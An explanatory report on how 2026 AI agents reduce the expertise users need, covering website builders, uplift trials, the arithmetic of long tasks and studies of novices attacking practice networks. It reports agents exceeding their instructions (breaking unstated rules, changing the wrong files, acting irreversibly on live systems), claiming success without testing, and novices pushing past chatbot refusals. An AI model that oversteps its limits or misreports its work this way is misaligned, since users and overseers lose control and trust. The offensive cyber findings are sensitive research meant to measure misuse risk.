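# How capable AI models reduce the expertise needed to direct them toward goals

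## What does it mean to need less expertise to direct an AI model?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including answers, plans and computer code. Directing one means giving it an instruction and correcting it until the result is good enough. In the early 2020s, people usually had to understand a technical task well enough to do much of it themselves before they could direct a model through it. The strongest models of 2026 can often start from a high-level objective, which states the desired result and leaves the method to the model. They plan the steps, write and run software, read the error messages and try again.

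People outside the technical professions have taken this up quickly. According to OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), by June 2026 more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, which OpenAI first built for programmers. About a fifth were not software developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Needing less expertise could also matter in hacking and biology, where a shortage of trained people has long limited who could do serious harm. How much it matters there depends on what kind of expertise the models replace.

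### What the user has to supply

*Subject expertise* is knowledge of the task's field, such as web programming, network security or virology. *Direction skill* is the ability to instruct a model, judge its output and correct its course. A third kind of expertise is the technical ability to set up tools by installing programs, opening accounts and connecting services to each other.

Expertise in a field and experience with AI models don't always occur in the same person. A virologist may never have used an AI model for anything longer than an email, while a computer science student who works with one all day may know no virology. The student is a novice at virology, meaning a person with little or no training in the field of the task. Researchers differ on who counts as a novice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards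 for experiments with human participants, says studies should define newness to the field and newness to AI separately.

A harmless task shows how the demands on the user have changed. Suppose the owner of a yoga studio wants a website where customers can book and pay for classes.

| The owner supplies | Text model, 2022 | Chatbot, 2024 | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | A list of the parts (a table of time slots, a rule against double booking, a payment step) and enough programming to request and repair each one | Enough programming to fit the code together and notice a bad design | Knowledge of the studio and of what a visitor should be able to do |
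| Direction skill | Text that the model will continue in a useful way, often with worked examples | A request in ordinary language, then many follow-ups with error messages pasted in | The outcome, any firm limits, and a test of the finished site |
| Tool set-up | Programming software, a server, a database, a payment account, a web address | The same, with the chatbot's instructions as a guide | An account and a login, and on some services a few installations, a payment provider and a web address |

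The odd demands of prompting in 2022 came from the way the models worked. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model, had learned to predict the next word on a web page, where the words after a request are often not an answer to it. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that users could coax the model into tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". When OpenAI simply asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang.

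OpenAI's remedy was further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained GPT-3 on both. Raters preferred the new version, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training therefore closed more of the gap than skilled prompting did, with no effort from the user. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. Getting a model to show the ability it has, whether through instructions, tools or effort, is called *elicitation*. From 2022 on, developers did more and more of it before the user typed anything.

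Models that followed instructions still did not help people who could not say what they needed. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) collected complaints from students who asked a model for code. One student had phrased a request as well as they could and, when it failed, "had no idea where to go from there". *Substance Beats Style* (2024) tested whether phrasing was to blame, using prompts that beginners had written for a 2022 code model, and found that missing information caused the failures, not the choice of words. Models from 2024 also struggled with the same prompts. A beginner who leaves out a rule against double booking, for example, has a gap in subject expertise that advice on wording will not fill. A model would fill it by supplying the rule unasked or by asking about it.

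Chatbots went some way towards that, since they could name the parts of a booking system as well as write them, but the rest of the work stayed with the user. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with little experience of web development, built an app that illustrates restaurant menus. He used *vibe coding*, which means instructing a model instead of writing the code. According to his account, *Vibe coding MenuGen*, the model wrote every line, and a first version ran on his own computer almost at once. He felt 80% done but was closer to 20%. He still had to set up access keys, hosting, sign-in, a web address and payments, mostly in the settings pages of other companies, which the model could not reach. He lost an hour because he had not copied some keys into the hosting service. He also noticed that the model was matching payments to customers by email address, so some people would have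 paid and received nothing. A yoga teacher might have got past the missing keys with patience, but spotting the payment flaw took someone who could reason about how software fails.

Karpathy wished for a platform that came with all these services already connected, and by 2026 companies were selling roughly that. *Build with an AI Agent*, a guide from the website-building company Wix, includes the example of a yoga studio site with class schedules and online payments. The owner types a description and logs in once. The agent works out which booking and payment components the site needs, creates the site, fills it with sample content, connects the pages to a live booking system and publishes it. It may ask whether to generate pictures or use placeholders, or what an ambiguous request meant. A good part of the progress since Karpathy's app therefore comes from companies that rebuilt their services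 so that a model could operate them, and it would have come more slowly from better models alone.

Some set-up is still necessary. Wix lists Node.js, a program for running web code, and an AI application such as Claude Code among the prerequisites for this route, though it says users can try it without installing anything. OpenAI removes that step by building and hosting sites inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI Academy's *Building Websites with ChatGPT Sites* (2026), a public class, required no experience of coding or web design. But according to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, an owner who wants to take payments must connect and maintain an outside payment service, and one who wants a custom web address must already own it.

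The skill of directing a model has changed more than it has shrunk. Developers used to write long scripts that told a model how to proceed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises them to drop many of those instructions, which were written for models that "needed more help staying on track" and can now narrow a model's search for a solution. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models can make the output worse. For OpenAI's newest models, *Using GPT-6.2* recommends stating the outcome and which decisions need the user. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests that users who don't know what to state have the model interview them, one question at a time, about whatever is still ambiguous. This directly addresses the trouble the beginning programmers had.

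Judging the result is harder to hand over to the model. In a typical error from the Wix guide, the agent builds a site that shows a fixed timetable when the owner wanted real bookings. The owner can fix this by telling the agent to use the booking component, but must first click on a class and notice that nothing happens. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who did this work well. She wrote a specification for an app that manages school trips, tested what the model built and had it correct the bugs, all in Romanian. She had already completed an online course in Google's AI tools and built more than 20 smaller projects, so she was fairly practised at directing a model.

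Building websites also makes novices look more capable. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that software with a visible interface is hard to produce but easy to check by looking at it. Even with this kind of software, people who had achieved more in computer science did better, as did better writers. Novices have less evidence to judge by when a mistake isn't visible, such as a security flaw or a failed step in a laboratory.

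### Advisers and operators

A chatbot that explains how to connect a payment service acts as an adviser, because it supplies knowledge and the person does the work. A model that makes the connection itself acts as an operator. Operators are *agents*, models that use software tools in repeated steps and read each result before choosing the next step. An agent needs a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The same model can be an adviser in a chat window and an operator inside a harness.

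A model acting as an adviser removes different barriers from one acting as an operator. Advice helps a person who lacks knowledge but can carry out instructions. It does much less for someone who cannot tell which line of an error message matters, or who gives up after the third failure. An operator takes over that work as well, provided the task happens inside a computer, as hacking mostly does. Growing a virus requires somebody to handle the cells and the equipment, so in biology a model remains largely an adviser unless it controls laboratory machines. Evidence from one field is therefore a poor guide to the other. Even within a field, evidence about chatbots is a poor guide to agents. A trial in which novices failed with a chatbot's advice is weak evidence of what they could get an agent to do.

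When a model does the work itself instead of advising, the user may not understand the result. Karpathy, for example, admits that he does not really know how his own app works. A person who follows a model's advice step by step at least sees the steps, and may learn something from them.

### Measuring the help

Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have had. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

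In a hypothetical example, 5 of 100 novices with ordinary internet access complete a task, while 20 of another 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model. The uplift is 15 percentage points as a difference (20% − 5%) and 4 as a ratio (20% ÷ 5%). If 60 in 100 experts complete the same task without the model and 80 in 100 with it, their uplift is larger as a difference, at 20 percentage points, but much smaller as a ratio, at about 1.3. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of the company Nord Security argues that AI gives novice hackers the greater advantage because they start from nothing. In the example above, novices gain more than experts only if uplift is measured as a ratio.

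Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A ratio can make a trivial change look dramatic (from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a fivefold uplift), and it is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which is common when the task is hard. The difference converts directly into a number of additional successes. If 1,000 novices attempt the task, a 15-point difference means 150 more successes.

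The choice of comparison group can change the result as much as the model does. Suppose a third group of 100 novices gets neither AI nor internet, and 1 of them succeeds. People with AI succeed 20 times as often as that group, but only 4 times as often as people with a search engine. Only the smaller figure describes what the AI added, since almost anyone who might misuse a model can also search the web. By 2026, people without a new model can still use last year's free chatbot, so a trial that bars its comparison group from all AI measures the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what that model would add to the AI people already have.

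Trials can understate or overstate how much a model helps. If members of the comparison group use a chatbot at home without telling the researchers, the measured uplift shrinks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists further problems that researchers raised in interviews. People with AI access often use the model less than the researchers expect, or rely on it so heavily that they forget they can also search the web. Training them in AI tools helps, but it may also teach them something about the subject, which would inflate the result if only their group were trained. Training both groups avoids this. The result of any such trial therefore depends partly on how well the participants direct the model, and a low score may reflect weak elicitation as easily as a weak model.

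The word "uplift" causes some confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK government's AI institute ties the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human participants in the comparison.

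### Script kiddies and agents

A "script kiddie" is someone who breaks into computers with attack programs that other people wrote. Security professionals have used the insult since the late 1980s for people who can do more than they understand. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. Once attack tools circulated widely, he says, the number of potential attackers grew well beyond the number of people who understood the attacks.

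Script kiddies, though, depended on a skilled programmer having already written and released a program for the flaw in question. If their target differed slightly from the one the programmer had in mind, the program failed and they could not repair it. Agents reduce that dependence because they can write and run such programs on demand, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report in which agents attempted the same hacking exercises as people with chatbots had in 2025. If a program fails, an agent can also examine the failure and rewrite the program to suit the target. Sperisen and colleagues say the remaining barrier for some non-technical people is installing and running the agent, and they expect it to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can talk a person through the installation.

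None of this improves the user's understanding. Script kiddies were notorious for leaving traces and misjudging the consequences of what they ran, and a novice with an agent may do the same with a more capable program.

### Why students of catastrophe care

People who study catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of technology to cause deaths or damage on a very large scale, see expertise as a safeguard that nobody had to design. Schneier points out that doctors all know how to poison someone and bridge engineers know where to place explosives. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches the skill also instils a moral code. He offers no figures, and the reason could also be that few people have the training, or that those who do have careers to lose. The worry remains whichever explanation is right, because a person who gets a model to do the work has gone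 through no training, joined no profession and put no career at stake. How much danger follows depends on how many such people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face.

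## How does a model turn a one-line goal into finished work?

Suppose the yoga studio's owner asks an agent for the booking website in one line. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next one. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe this loop as the pattern behind both commercial and open coding agents. Building the site might take a hundred rounds, and the owner doesn't need to read any of them.

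### From request to finished site

The model begins by inferring what the owner left out. It can supply the rule against double booking from its training and get prices from any files the owner has shared. It then splits the goal into tasks, such as building a timetable, a booking form and a payment page. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says it has seen models form and carry out plans of this kind and pursue sub-goals toward a larger aim.

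Next the model writes code, runs it and reads the output. If the payment page fails to load, the model receives the error message as text on its next turn. It might add a missing setting and try again, or drop the approach if it fails twice in the same way. A careful agent also tests the result, for example by trying to book the last place twice. It stops when it sends the owner a message instead of taking another action, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, turns or cost.

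An agent may also misjudge when to stop. It may report success without having tested anything, or carry on to no purpose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague in a simulated company and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

The program that runs the loop can be very simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines a research prototype whose loop is shorter than the model's standing instructions, which fill 33 lines. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code, a commercial agent, build a new coding agent from a 926-word specification. The new agent then built another from the same specification.

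Harnesses differ more in what they let the model do and remember. Stanford researchers built one in 2024 that showed the model only the original task and its last three exchanges, so the model lost older findings unless it kept copying them into its notes. On a software benchmark, AISI found that the best available harnesses raised success by almost 40% over a minimal one in late 2024, when the gap was widest. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference. Either way, people who install a good harness benefit from some of its developer's skill.

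### The training behind it

Instruction training like that used for InstructGPT teaches a model to treat a sentence as a task to carry out. It prepares the model less well for a task with a hundred steps, because examples of good answers seldom show someone making a mistake and correcting it.

Developers therefore added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or software with tests. The model attempts each task many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write down the correct steps. If the model succeeds more often when it rereads error messages or tests its work before finishing, training strengthens those habits.

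Getting a model to reason step by step was once the user's work, and developers have since taken it over. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), users at first had to write worked examples of the reasoning for each new kind of problem. Researchers then found that a generic request to think step by step could often replace some of that work, and developers went on to train models to reason this way. By late 2026 the request added little, because strong models already reasoned without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models, and the most accurate gained only 2.7 points from the request over simply being asked for an answer. The gain was 16 points over answers that the researchers forced the model to give immediately, so reasoning itself still helps a good deal.

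*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many steps models can carry out when they already have the plan and the knowledge. Each model got a list of words with numbers attached and had to keep a running total as the words came up. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could not get through four steps at once. DeepSeek-R1, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Some of R1's lead over V3 comes from being able to reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

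### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 50-step job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%.

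Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many steps a job can have before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model that looks only slightly better on short questions may therefore be able to finish jobs several times as long.

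Suppose the agent notices a share *d* of its failed steps and retries each of them once, with the same chance of success, *p*, as on the first attempt. A step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. With *p* at 95% and *d* at 90%, that is about 99.3%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises from 8% to 70%.

| Success per attempt | No errors noticed | Half noticed | 90% noticed |
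|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

Noticing errors helps more than persistence. Unlimited retries would raise the 70% only to 77%, because the errors the agent never noticed would remain.

A person no longer has to steer the agent if it can catch most of its own errors. At 95% reliability per step, a 50-step job contains two or three errors on average. If the agent catches none of them, someone who understands the work must. If it catches and fixes 90%, about two jobs in ten still fail, and the user can run those again. Three independent attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one good result. The user then only has to recognise which attempt worked. That is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, where the hidden text is either found or not, and much harder when the goal is to find a flaw in how a website matches payments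 to customers.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) finds suggestive evidence that agents fail at a constant rate. If the rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) look less regular. Across 10 models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. One model's success rate on long tasks was 22%, compared with the 33% the formula predicted, apparently because agents that had formed a wrong idea tended to persist in it.

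Sinha and colleagues observed something similar when they planted false answers in a model's history. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the assumption of independent errors is useful only as a baseline, since long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

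Failed runs often contain information that could have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failures from published collections of agent runs. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. But it suggests that models would gain more from paying attention to the results they already see than from seeing more results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, attributes the growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

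By 2026, models could recover from mistakes well enough to do long jobs. In the tests for AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that success rate would imply about a 98.4% chance of completing each step, counting recoveries from mistakes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per run and thinks a larger allowance would have improved performance.

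### Guided and unguided runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early security benchmark, directly tested whether steering helps by giving eight models 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. In unguided runs, the agent received only the goal and some starting files. In guided runs, it worked through a series of questions leading towards the solution, such as which file contained the weakness. Someone who understood the challenge had written these questions, so they stand in for the guidance of an expert working alongside the user.

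Expert guidance made surprisingly little difference. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges without it and 17.5% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. The average across all eight models rose from 9.7% to 10.9%. Each challenge was worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one or two challenges. The guided agents also had more turns on challenges with many questions. Guidance did help with slightly harder challenges. Without it, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with it GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes.

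The 2024 models mostly failed because they lacked the ability to carry out the attack, and hints couldn't give them that ability. Later models have it, so they need the hints less. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran a harder variant of Cybench and gave the agents only three tools: a command line, Python and a way to submit answers.

### Wording and missing facts

Advice on prompting used to dwell on phrasing, which now matters much less. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 100 times in each of four phrasings. Saying please rather than giving an order made no overall difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. It changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but in both directions and for no evident reason, so a user could not have exploited it.

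Removing an instruction about the answer's format cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right on a majority of tries barely changed.

The wording of a prompt can change how much reasoning an agent does more than it changes the outcome. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) added an instruction to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. Six open models then did between 2.4 and 7.4 times as much reasoning, and their success rate went from 96.5% to 95.2%. On easy tasks, the agents also did things beyond the request about three times as often. A novice who has never read a prompting guide is no worse off for leaving out such an instruction.

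The value of detail depends on what kind of detail it is. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) made the descriptions of programming problems vaguer and found almost no net effect on one well-known benchmark. Removing a constraint sometimes led to correct code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents did much worse with a long-winded description because it was missing information. The effect disappeared once the long version conveyed the same facts as the short one.

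A larger effect appears when people have to state rules the model can't be expected to know. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people used GPT-4o to write small programs, including one that suggested meeting times. A third prompted however they liked. Another third first filled in a form covering the goal, inputs, outputs and basic constraints, which reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. The rest also had to list what must always hold, what the program must never do, the unusual cases and how to break ties, which reduced failures by 47.2%.

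The participants who wrote no such list also overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points. All 72 participants had taken a course in specifying software, so they could fill in a demanding form that a novice might not manage. The tests also favoured thorough specification, because they covered plausible rules that the task description left out. The study used GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026.

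Newer models still struggle when an essential fact is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks that involve using outside services. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task within three tries, but solved only 47% of the versions with missing details. Agents had consistently failed half of those versions in trials, so the drop is not an estimate of how much performance would fall in everyday use.

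The drop was smaller on software repairs, perhaps because existing code contains many of the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96% to 79% on these tasks. Vague references such as "the file" could be worse than leaving the detail out, because they often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption.

### The cost of a short goal

A short goal leaves the model to choose the means, including ones the user would have forbidden. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs, and varied what the instructions left out. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when the instructions stated everything and 25.0% when the goal was vague. The drop was partly because agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply and were scored as failures.

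The results were quite different when the goal was clear but the limits were missing. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and every completed run broke one of the unstated rules. The agents couldn't have known some of those rules, and the researchers had deliberately made forbidden tools available, so this is hardly disobedience. But a user who judges by the finished product would see nothing wrong. *The Horizon Gap* warns that stated limits can also get lost, because a harness that condenses a long history to save space may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

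The limits in these tests protect things like private data and other people's files. A malicious user may not care about protecting those, and so loses less by leaving the limits out of their instructions. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to state other limits.

Ji and colleagues examined what happens when the target of an instruction is unclear. They gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old versions of code, with 32 variants of the instruction for each. No human approved individual actions. In the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, including the many where agents held back, the figure was 27% to 46%. Naming the exact object made the most difference. Agents that acted got it right 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the object,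 and 8.6% of the time when the reference was vaguest.

The size of the possible damage barely affected whether the models acted. They did so in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems and 65.5% of runs on contained ones. Several of the models were small and cheap, and stronger models may be more careful. Outside the laboratory, agents from several companies have acted irreversibly on live systems in ways their users did not intend. Asking for approval before each action is a weak protection, since Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests, according to Anthropic.

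Questions from the agent would help more, but many agents seldom ask them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on vague descriptions of software faults, and the agents went ahead without asking questions unless the researchers told them to ask. Requiring them to ask raised success by up to 74%. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from 47% to 78% when it could question a simulated user.

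The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% inside another. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering agents' questions would mostly help them finish incomplete work and would do little to stop them breaking rules, because agents rarely ask about a limit they don't know exists.

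Developers can train models to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded a model for questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success on vague software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Novices particularly need questions they can answer. For example, the owner of a yoga studio can't choose between two ways of storing bookings, but can say whether customers may cancel on the day of a class.

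## Can people without security training now carry out expert hacking tasks?

In late 2025, novices advised by chatbots mostly failed at realistic network security exercises. A few months later, an agent finished the same exercises in under an hour each, using instructions that contained no security knowledge, although those instructions came from researchers rather than novices.

### Novices with chatbots

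AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND sorted participants into novices and technical participants, and some of the technical group had a security background.

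The exercises were three attack chains, each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack on a practice system. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker could use. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, although participants had eight hours to work on them. Most of the estimates of AI's effect, including those for whole attacks, were not statistically significant.

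AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Counting finished attacks captures little of this help. It could matter more outside the trial, where beginners who have started can continue for weeks.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. The novices who finished with AI probably included some weaker ones who would have given up without it, which would make the figures understate how much time AI saved.

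Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested chatbots with their safeguards on, so it may understate how much the same models would help someone who met no refusals.

### What an insignificant result can show

A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could easily have produced one as large. Such a result does not mean AI had no effect, especially in a small trial. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices finish a challenge without AI and 15 of 40 finish it with AI. RAND's groups would have been about this size if its participants had divided evenly into novices and technical people. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −2 to +37. AI might have had no effect or nearly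 tripled the success rate. A trial would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17.5-point effect.

The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain estimates. In the example, a 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of about ±28 points. RAND describes the evidence for a larger novice gain as limited.

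The harder chains are more informative because almost everyone failed them. If nobody in a group of 40 succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 7%. The trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent attackers within a day. It could not have detected a rise from one success in 10,000 to one in 100, which would still matter if many people tried.

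*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used easier tasks and a finer measure, and did find an effect. The researchers wrote eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt, and had experts check that each step was feasible. In 101 attempts, 38 novices worked either with code from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

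A second analysis in the same study estimated the effect for each of the eight tasks and then combined the estimates. A random participant with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of outdoing a random participant without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this analysis can't rule out that AI code had no effect. With only eight tasks, it had little statistical power to do so.

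Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without help, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of that may be regression to the mean, since people who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, with or without help. Che and colleagues found that the ten models they tested rarely refused individual steps, even though those models identified the safety concern in a separate evaluation. Novices in their study therefore got usable code more readily than many of RAND's participants.

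The novices in both studies still had to run the code, understand the output and decide what to try next, because neither study let them hand the whole task to an agent.

### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than US$20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful security knowledge. During the runs, the researchers mainly helped by working around processes that had hung.

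From this they conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve the challenges without security expertise. The conclusion is plausible, but no new novices took part. The people using Claude Code had designed a hacking trial and knew what a solution looked like. They could also tell a stuck process from a slow one, which depends more on skill at directing a model and general computing experience than on security knowledge. A computer science student would probably manage it, but someone who had never opened a command line might keep waiting for a program that had stopped.

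The retest also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes a similar change in how the security company Forescout tested whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Forescout first tested models by chatting with them, then gave later ones a command line and analysis tools. Some public models could then find and exploit vulnerabilities without elaborate prompting, but false alarms were still common and only a few models handled the harder tasks well.

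In one of RAND's low-cost runs, an agent found and used the progress a different model had left behind on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a danger in its own right, since agents might exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. The reuse also means that not every run started from an untouched system.

The largest limit of the exercises is that every target contained a deliberately planted weakness and nobody was watching for intruders. The agent didn't need to avoid detection, and the user only had to check whether it had found the hidden text. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tests should now include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

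The trial is therefore now weak evidence of what a novice could do in 2026 on exercises like RAND's. If an agent succeeds with instructions that contain no security knowledge, its user does not need expertise in the subject. It is not yet known how often real beginners would get the agent running, keep it running and notice when it had gone wrong. RAND could find out by repeating the trial with agents.

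Data from security competitions offer a rough substitute, and they conflict. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day capture-the-flag contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The contest was not an experiment, so teams that chose agents may have differed in other ways. The results came out in March 2026, so the teams probably used weaker models than those in RAND's retest. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that beginners using an agent will do as well as researchers using it.

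CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* points in the other direction. In its contest data, participants solved historically slow challenges faster, and more people took part in categories where novices had seldom succeeded. The organisers consider AI the most plausible main cause. In 2026 some participants directed AI agents at the competition itself, and the logs contain many wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type. Some of this behaviour led to disqualification. It would also alert a security team, and a novice might not know that the agent was doing it.

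### Finding flaws that nobody had planted

Security experts earn much of their standing by finding *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, and writing *exploits* for them. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something the system's owner did not allow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

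The set-up required little from that user. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment, started Claude Code and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and repeated this until it either wrote a report with a working demonstration or concluded that there was no flaw. To cover a large project, the researchers had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started separate agents on different files. A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. The model and a simple harness did much of what an experienced bug hunter would contribute, such as deciding where to look and which findings to drop.

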